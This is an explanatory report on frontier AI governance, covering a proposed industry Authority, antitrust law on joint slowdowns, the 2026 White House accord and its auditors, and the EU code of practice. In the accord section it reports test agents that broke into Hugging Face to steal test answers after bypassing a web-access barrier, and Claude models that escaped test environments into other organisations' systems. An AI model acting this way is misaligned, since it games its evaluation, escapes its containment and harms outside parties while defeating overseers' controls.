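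They compared industry funding to the way bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, a system that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually move the board away from public priorities. The independent majority that Hassabis wants would therefore help but not guarantee independence. Who appoints the first board also matters, and in the private version, a working group of the three companies is drawing up the list.

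Nguyen and colleagues would separate three functions from the start: defining what counts as safe, building the testing tools, and carrying out the evaluations. AI companies could not fund the definitions, but they could fund testing tools shared by all evaluators. This is stricter than the Hassabis framework, in which one body does most of this work with mostly industry money. The standards would need another source of funding, most likely the government.

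A government body might not be independent either. Gadinis points out that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president can dismiss the head of any federal agency except the Federal Reserve. He concludes that any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House, and prefers private standard-setters who take no orders from the firms that fund them. The events of June support his worry about political control. But his solution needs someone, probably a government, to require developers to follow the private standards.

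National security is the strongest reason for official involvement. Nguyen and colleagues observe that FINRA's inspections have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body that tests every frontier model before release would soon know which models can break into which systems, and foreign spies would want that knowledge. Hassabis planned to bring in federal agencies and the national laboratories for such work. A private Authority could hire security experts, but it could not see classified intelligence unless the government shared it. OpenAI's June blueprint likewise listed classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence among the things no private company can replicate.

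A body acceptable to its three founders may also have little standing with anyone else. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Europe and Asia to hesitate to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They also think the public would distrust a body that tested only for the dangers that companies and security agencies fear, while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September, two days before news of the Authority broke. But a body that tried to test for every social effect of AI might test for none of them well, and the case for pre-release testing is strongest where the harm would be sudden and severe.

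A private body could quickly improve outside evaluators' access to frontier models. Companies currently grant this access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. The Authority's founders could commit by contract to give it access to every frontier model they develop, and their money could pay for testers whom a government agency could not afford. But a contractual promise to a body that the companies control is weaker than a legal duty, and developers that don't join would have no obligation to the Authority.

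Public and private bodies would face the same measurement problem. The science of testing frontier models is not settled, and Nguyen and colleagues note that results often carry unreported uncertainty and that a certificate goes out of date when the system changes. Quarterly renewal and held-out tests deal with worn-out benchmarks and developers who train models on the questions. They do not show whether a low score means that a model is harmless or that the testers failed to bring out its abilities. Anthropic gave a similar uncertainty as one reason for loosening its own framework. The uncertainty also affects the timetable in the Hassabis plan, because the compulsory phase begins only once the tests have proved robust, and a developer that disliked compulsion could argue for years that they had not.

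### Small developers and open models

Critics of the plan say the leading developers would be writing rules to keep others out. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported his view that everyone accepts that AI needs guardrails and the dispute is over "who writes them". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce antitrust law, made a similar complaint about companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. "They're asking for barriers to entry," he said (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name a company.

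Hassabis replies that models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt, and that open-source developers would have seats on the board. Any organisation could become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model, and the same rules would apply to open and closed models from any country. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model, or trains a small model of its own, would have no new paperwork.

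How far the exemption protects small developers depends on how the body updates its thresholds. Hassabis wants the benchmarks to "keep pace with evolving AI capabilities", which could mean either keeping a fixed threshold or raising it as the leading models improve. Suppose today's frontier models score 80 on a test of hacking ability, and a small developer will reach 80 next year, when the leaders are at 95. If the threshold stays at 80 because the danger begins there, the small developer comes under the rules next year. If it rises to 95, the small developer remains exempt but can release a model as dangerous as the ones that needed a review the year before. Hassabis told Axios that today's hacking abilities, and worse biological and nuclear threats, could be in open-source models within 18 months. That suggests a fixed threshold for the most dangerous abilities, and therefore a smaller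 exemption than the essay seems to imply.

A company that serves its model online can fix a flaw or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Open-weight developers let anyone download their models, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A cautious testing body would therefore have good reason to hold open models to a stricter standard before release. If closed competitors funded that body, it would also have an incentive to do so to favor them, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive was at work. A ban from the US market would also be difficult to enforce against a foreign model that Americans can download.

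The exemption also doesn't help a challenger that is about to catch up. That company would have to submit its best model, perhaps weeks before launch, to a body funded by its rivals, and pass tests those rivals helped design. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, government contacts and technical staff for a complex certification process. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the Authority's first round of assessments, according to Li, although their models could come under its standards later. That spares them some trouble at first, but the standards may be hard to change by the time they apply to these developers' models.

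None of this proves that the companies have bad motives. Rules against severe risks will apply mainly to frontier developers, whoever writes them, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be the first to pay for testing. The authority could answer much of the criticism by giving seats to outsiders, publishing its reasons with each decision and allowing appeals to someone the founders do not pay. The reports so far do not mention a right of appeal.

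### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, regardless of the justification.

Agreements on technical standards usually come under the rule of reason, because standards often help competition. If all plug makers use the same shape, buyers can choose between them more easily. A 2004 law guarantees this treatment to standards organisations whose procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal, but not to the companies that take part. The Authority could therefore write tests, publish them and certify auditors at fairly low legal risk, particularly if it admitted developers other than its founders.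 One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said a standards organisation may be able to address safety concerns within existing law.

The antitrust risk rises when competitors enforce a standard by jointly refusing to do business with anyone who fails it. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that gas companies would not supply gas for its burners because they lacked an industry association's seal of approval. It alleged that the association's tests were not objective and that the manufacturer's competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court held that the alleged conduct would violate the Sherman Act. Later decisions gave associations more room to set reasonable membership rules, but less room when their members control something competitors need.

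A similar case could easily arise in AI. Google rents out computing power as well as building models. If the Authority's members agreed to deny computing power to any developer without a certificate, the Authority would have an effective penalty, but the excluded developer would have good grounds to sue. A company that decides on its own not to serve an unsafe developer takes a much smaller legal risk.

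Competitors can also abuse the process of writing a standard. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring cited safety concerns and recruited new members to a fire-safety association to vote down a proposal to allow plastic pipe. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube* (1988) that their role in a private standards process did not shield them from antitrust liability.

An agreed slowdown is riskier still. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that an agreement to stop developing or releasing products looks like a restriction of output, a standard example of a *per se* violation. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a danger test stops work on it and notifies the other developers. The others then stop work on similar models until somebody has investigated and reduced the danger.

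The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If they sign a joint agreement, a court may condemn it without considering safety. Felstead finds an intermediate version more defensible, in which each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, and the auditor triggers the pauses. The Authority could be that auditor. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product, and a court might treat the separate contracts as one common arrangement. The commitment, verification and penalties that would make a pause hold are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

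The companies also cannot count on a court to accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient when the danger is catastrophic and falls on people who have no dealings with the companies, but a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

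In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to slow down the improvement of their products. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs allege potential harm to paying subscribers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent.

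Executives who publicly support each other's ideas have not necessarily agreed to anything. OpenAI confirmed several weeks of actual cooperation, but the reports describe it as work on standards, so the plaintiffs will need to show that it also covered the pace of development. Even a weak case may have an effect, because lawyers who see their clients' essays quoted in a complaint are likely to advise them to talk less to competitors. An earlier article in Lawfare suggested that fear of regulators may explain why a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only models they had already released.

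### What an exemption would need

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, published in October. As the headline suggests, the administration was unsympathetic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance on what is allowed.

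The existing ways to get official antitrust guidance are poorly suited to AI. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion, but Just Security reports that either often takes months. In February the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines for cooperation between competitors, and the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked them to include clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. This is probably right for sharing test methods and incident reports, but guidance would help much less with a slowdown because it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as those in *Buist*.

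Only Congress can stop such lawsuits in advance, and it would have to define the protected conduct precisely. For example, a U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that exchange information in good faith about certain security risks, or make agreements to reduce them, if that is their only purpose. The risks include attempts to reconstruct a model's capabilities and attacks that use malicious code or manipulated data. Those provisions would suit a warning about an attack much better than a decision to stop training larger models.

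An exemption for a slowdown would need further conditions. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, and the exemption could require the companies to settle all three in advance. It would also have to exclude agreements on prices and customers, and give the decision to someone who does not profit from the delay. Otherwise the leading developers could call a pause whenever a competitor was about to overtake them.

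Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require every frontier developer to halt at a defined danger threshold. A company that halted would then be obeying the law, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. He also thinks this is the least likely outcome in the near term. Under such a statute, the Authority could write the tests and certify the auditors, while a public agency ordered the halt. Without such a statute, the founders cannot safely give their private body the power to coordinate a slowdown, a power Hassabis wanted the federal body to have.

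## The White House accord of September 2026 and its outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, five days after news of the planned Authority broke, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to have outside auditors assess their safety controls, a commitment that went further than the White House commitments of 2023. But each company picks its own auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for breaking its commitments. Any punishment would have to come from general laws on deception, securities, company directors and government contracts.

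### The Hugging Face incident

The accord followed a series of security failures at the companies that signed it. The best known happened in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a group of AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own testing until days later.

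According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in August that the model had got past an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. An auditor who only checked that the mechanism existed would have found nothing wrong. To find the flaw, the auditor would have had to test whether the mechanism could be bypassed.

The *New York Times* reported that, months before the break-in, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security. According to Duball's account of that report, executives called for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without proper security checks.

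Two other signatories reported similar incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects these disclosures to the accord's clause that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. That clause is the clearest sign that the incidents shaped the text, although the resignations and calls for a slowdown in September added to the pressure.

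### Four layers of control

The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. It sets out four things that a company training and deploying frontier models should have.

The company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The risks to watch include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. A separate internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these groups and make sure the company acts on them.

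In a case like the Hugging Face incident, the control is the barrier between the test and the web. The internal team tries to get an agent past it before the test begins. The outside auditor makes its own attempts and compares its results with the team's report. If an agent gets through, the board committee hears about it from someone other than the manager who wants the test finished, and can insist on a repair.

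Large companies already organise their accounts in much the same way, with a finance department, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But accountants check a company's books against published accounting rules, while the accord contains no tests or thresholds, and "robust internal controls" could mean almost anything. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, but until those are written, each company effectively sets its own.

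Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Elon Musk signed the accord. Musk signed for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. No foreign developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, although both develop AI models and had joined the 2023 commitments.

On the same day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that the accord uses the new term for AI in general, so its title does not refer to machines cleverer than people. Some reports call the accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

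### The deadlines of December and January

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the five commitments.

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
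| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor examines, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What counts as the minimum |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Whether the meeting takes place |

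The deadlines are in an awkward order. A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have even minimum standards for the auditor to check. Until then, the auditor could check the company against its published safety framework, but the most important promises in those frameworks are often too vague to audit. The board committee may also hold its first meeting before the auditor has found anything. A company could meet every deadline and still reach the end of 2027 without a finished audit.

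The dates are still an improvement on a general promise of robust controls, which outsiders could not have tested. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, provided that the company names the firm.

### Laws that could reach a broken promise

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Asked about misuse of the models, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC, the agency with the most direct power over a company that breaks a public promise.

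The FTC can act against deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. For decades the agency has brought cases over broken promises, particularly about privacy, and one of the best known involved Meta, a signatory of the accord. In 2011 the company, then called Facebook, settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it accepted a 20-year order governing its conduct. The FTC later accused it of violating that order, and in 2019, eight years after the first settlement, the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

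It would be easy to make a case against a company that announced an independent audit it had not commissioned. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust", or that any customer cared, would be harder. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Zuckerberg says the companies want to give "the American people and our customers confidence" in how the technology works. A lawyer could cite this as evidence that the signatories expected the promise to influence buyers.

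The FTC might not bring a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines. He would probably hear early about a breach, but he would have to punish companies for breaching an arrangement he helps to run, and the president can dismiss him.

State attorneys general depend less on the White House. They enforce similar state laws, many of which allow fines for a first violation. California's Supreme Court has also read the state's law broadly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), it let a consumer sue over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though they appeared in places such as press releases and letters rather than ordinary advertisements. Nike later settled. A safety promise made at the White House is similar to those statements.

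Investors have some of the strongest rights, especially when a company first sells shares to the public. A company is liable for an important false statement in its registration documents even if it made an honest mistake. This could soon matter to Anthropic, which has published a prospectus for a public offering. According to Duball, the prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that OpenAI has put off going public this year. The general rule against securities fraud also covers private share sales, but under that rule an investor has to prove that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly.

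The SEC's case against the Brazilian mining company Vale is a useful precedent because it involved safety audits. One of Vale's dams collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of manipulating audits of the dam, obtaining fraudulent stability certificates and misleading investors about the dam's safety. Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle. An AI developer that misled its auditor and then cited the audit to investors would risk a similar case.

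But courts usually dismiss claims based on vague aspirations. The Supreme Court also held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not breach the main part of the fraud rule, so a company that quietly let its auditor's contract lapse might be safe as long as its other statements did not imply that the audits were continuing.

Directors can also be personally liable for failing to oversee their company. To hold them liable under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, shareholders must show that the board made no real effort to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board had no committee or regular process for discussing food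 safety.

The accord's board committee would help directors defend themselves against that kind of claim. It would also make it much harder for them to plead ignorance, because an auditor's report of a serious flaw is a written warning. But judges apply the doctrine mainly to breaches of law and seldom find directors liable. Breaking the accord is not in itself illegal, so shareholders would need to connect it to some other legal duty.

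OpenAI's board has a firmer obligation. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that its safety committee could halt the release of a model. The accord contains a similar arrangement, but OpenAI made this agreement with a public official.

The government could use its purchasing to make the accord a contractual duty fairly quickly. If a federal contract required the four layers of control, an agency could cancel the contract of a supplier that lacked them. A supplier that lied about its controls would be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees can bring such cases themselves and keep part of the money. Since 2021 the Justice Department has used the Act against contractors that overstated their cybersecurity.

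But the accord does not tie federal purchases to compliance. The damages would also depend on the contract. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for the first year, and damages of three times that amount would deter nobody. Losing a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, or being banned from all federal business, would hurt more.

Finally, people harmed by a model can sue over the harm itself. OpenAI already faces a class action in San Francisco, which alleges that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer-fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even though its agents acted autonomously. The accord could matter in future negligence cases, since courts treat an industry's normal precautions as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A plaintiff could point out that six leading developers accepted the need for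 an outside auditor, and might use this even against Microsoft or Amazon, which never signed.

Most of these laws punish false statements or the harm that follows, and do not require an audit. They also give companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that says only that it "takes safety seriously" is much harder to sue than one that publishes a detailed list of its controls.

### What makes an auditor independent

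The accord requires an "independent" auditor but does not define the term. A company could hire an accounting firm, a law firm, a nonprofit research group or a newly founded start-up.

The most obvious difficulty is that an auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to please it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. For one group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants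 reduced their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect was due to the central fund. Smoke is also easier to re-measure than a model's tendency to deceive. But AI companies could copy the main idea by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the auditors. Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditors.

The scope of the audit matters just as much. If a company asks an auditor only to confirm that it ran a biological-weapons test before release, the auditor could truthfully do so even if the test was too weak to find anything. An auditor that sets its own questions can also assess whether the test was adequate.

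An auditor who can only send questions to the public version of a model will learn little about the company's controls. A proper audit may require access to internal test results, security logs, and versions of the model without safeguards, as well as private conversations with staff.

Without a right to publish, an auditor can report its findings only to the people who hired it. Companies have legitimate reasons to remove some details, such as a working method for bypassing a safeguard. But if the company alone decides what is confidential, it can also remove an embarrassing conclusion. One way to limit this is to let the auditor state publicly that the company cut something and whether the cut affected the findings.

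An auditor that takes no fee can still have conflicts of interest. It may own shares in the developer or a competitor, or sell the developer other services. Its staff may hope to work for the developer, which is a particular problem in AI because few people understand frontier models and developers pay them well. Rules on shareholdings and a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited would help.

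Accreditation lets an outside body check the auditors themselves. That body can exclude firms that lack the necessary skills or independence, and withdraw approval from those that do poor work. Audit firms would also profit from accreditation rules, which create demand for their services and make it harder for new competitors to enter. Their calls for accreditation therefore deserve the same caution as frontier developers' calls for regulation. Some already have a commercial stake in the standards. Deutscher mentions AIUC, a start-up whose business includes insurance for companies that use AI agents, and which published a framework for AI safety audits in 2025 with advice from several AI companies. These commercial interests don't make accreditation a bad idea, but the firms that need approval should not control the body that grants it.

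Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and might be strong enough to support a treaty between rival countries. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Both a two-week review and a permanent inspection would count as external audits under the accord, and a scale like this would let customers tell them apart.

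### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two signatories had given outsiders access before the deadlines appeared. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, roughly the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

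OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, with Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which develop tools for examining how models work. Each organisation assesses a subject agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

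Anthropic's terms for METR appear stronger on access and scope. Assessors who can move around a company much as employees do may find problems that nobody thought to put in a contract, and that an assessor with an agreed subject could more easily miss. OpenAI's advantage is that it has four outside organisations with different methods. They are less likely to all miss the same problem, and the company cannot silence all outside criticism by falling out with one of them. The difference is smaller on publication, where much depends on how often each company uses its right to redact.

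Comparing the two arrangements to bank examination makes them sound stronger than they are. A bank examiner works for a public authority, has a legal right to see the bank's records and can start a process that ends in a fine or an order. The bank cannot send the examiner away. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them, and OpenAI likewise invited its assessors.

Payment may be less of a problem for METR, which has traditionally refused money from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. But METR now depends on two competing companies for the access it needs to do its work. Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, so OpenAI has admitted an assessor in which a competitor has held a stake.

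Either company might try to meet the December deadline by naming an assessor it already uses, since the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". That would be reasonable only if the assessor's job included checking the company's controls. An assessor that measures whether a model can hack does not necessarily check whether the company keeps the model off the web during the test.

### The case for the accord and its critics

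The strongest argument for the accord is that it has been signed, while Congress has been unable to agree on a federal law. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the speed of the technology had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report. The accord should put an outside auditor in all six companies about three months after the signing. Meta and Nvidia may have signed because it was voluntary; their chief executives reportedly helped to stop the administration's plan for a stronger body.

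The accord's flexibility is also an advantage. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier developer, and a detailed statute could lock a poor method into law. Under the accord, companies can try different arrangements and copy those that work. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg called the measures "a start", and the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law.

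Critics doubt that the companies will keep to the accord when it becomes expensive. Safety advocates object that "morally binding" is not the same as enforceable (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, a race whose costs fall on the public.

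The record of earlier pledges supports the critics. Companies best kept the promises of 2023 that took little effort or helped with marketing, and they loosened their own frameworks when competition increased. Hiring an auditor is easy, but delaying a launch will be harder if the auditor reports a serious flaw a week beforehand, and the accord does not require the company to wait. Trump's comments on the day he signed the accord were not encouraging either. He told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models, which the accord relies on outside auditors to do.

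In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation drafted these ten principles for responsible AI after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland.

The signatories could answer much of the criticism without a new law. Each could publish its auditor's name, the scope of the contract, the audit's deadline and a summary of the findings. Customers and competitors would then know what the company had promised. So would the FTC, state attorneys general and investors' lawyers, which is why a company's own lawyers may well advise against publishing.

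## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, four of the six companies that signed the White House accord, had made more detailed safety promises a year earlier by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Like the accord, the code is voluntary, but it describes one way to meet duties that a binding law, the AI Act, imposes on every developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. A developer can leave the code at any time, but the Act still applies to it unless it leaves the European market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that break the Act.

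The Act's reliance on a code was a compromise. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in response to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy, worried about the effect on their own developers, proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, with no sanctions at first. The final Act, in force since August 2024, states the duties in general terms and leaves most of the detail to a code.

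### Duties under the AI Act

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Their developers must document how they built the model, give useful information to companies that build products on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of most free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

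Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. These harms include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders.

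The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that total in under twelve days at full speed. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that is unusually capable. Designation addresses the problem that led Hassabis to prefer benchmarks, but only if the Commission notices the model.

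The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication.

### How outside experts wrote the code

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting but left the writing to 13 independent experts (World Internet Conference, 2025), whom it appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, civil society and governments signed up to take part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and collected comments on each. The chairs missed the original deadline in May. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025 and endorsed it on 1 August, the day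 before the duties began to apply.

Outside chairs made it harder for developers to write their own rules, but the companies still had a good deal of influence. Campaign groups complained that model developers got their own workshops with the chairs. When the final text appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, reassured companies that "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," IAPP reported.

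The code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover all developers of general-purpose models, but its safety and security chapter covers only the few whose models pose systemic risk.

### What the safety chapter requires

A developer first writes a safety framework, in which it must define tiers of risk, state which ones it considers acceptable, and explain when it will run further tests. It must finalize the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

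Next the developer identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others that its model might create. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the chapter's sources of risk include adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems, so the chapter covers agents reasonably well.

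The developer then analyses each risk. Suppose its framework allows the release of a model that can find flaws in ordinary software, but not one that can break into a well-defended bank's network. The developer would test the model's hacking ability, work out how criminals might use it, and estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it closely resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

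The results determine whether the developer may go ahead. It has to leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model. If the model falls into the forbidden tier, the developer must add safeguards and assess it again, or hold it back. It must also secure the model's weights against theft, including by its own employees.

By the time a developer releases a model, it should have sent the AI Office a report explaining the tests, the safeguards and the decision to release it. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one.

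The chapter also requires developers to assign responsibility for risk internally. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), there are four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. These resemble the four layers in the White House accord. Developers must also give the people with these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power.

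After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline depends on the harm.

| Incident involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

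After the initial report, updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the developer resolving the incident. The deadline for the initial report runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be some time after the incident. OpenAI, for example, took days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests.

### What signing changes

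A signatory can use its compliance with the code as evidence that it complies with the Act. The European Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways, and its *General FAQ* adds that signatories "benefit from increased trust". The Commission must also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

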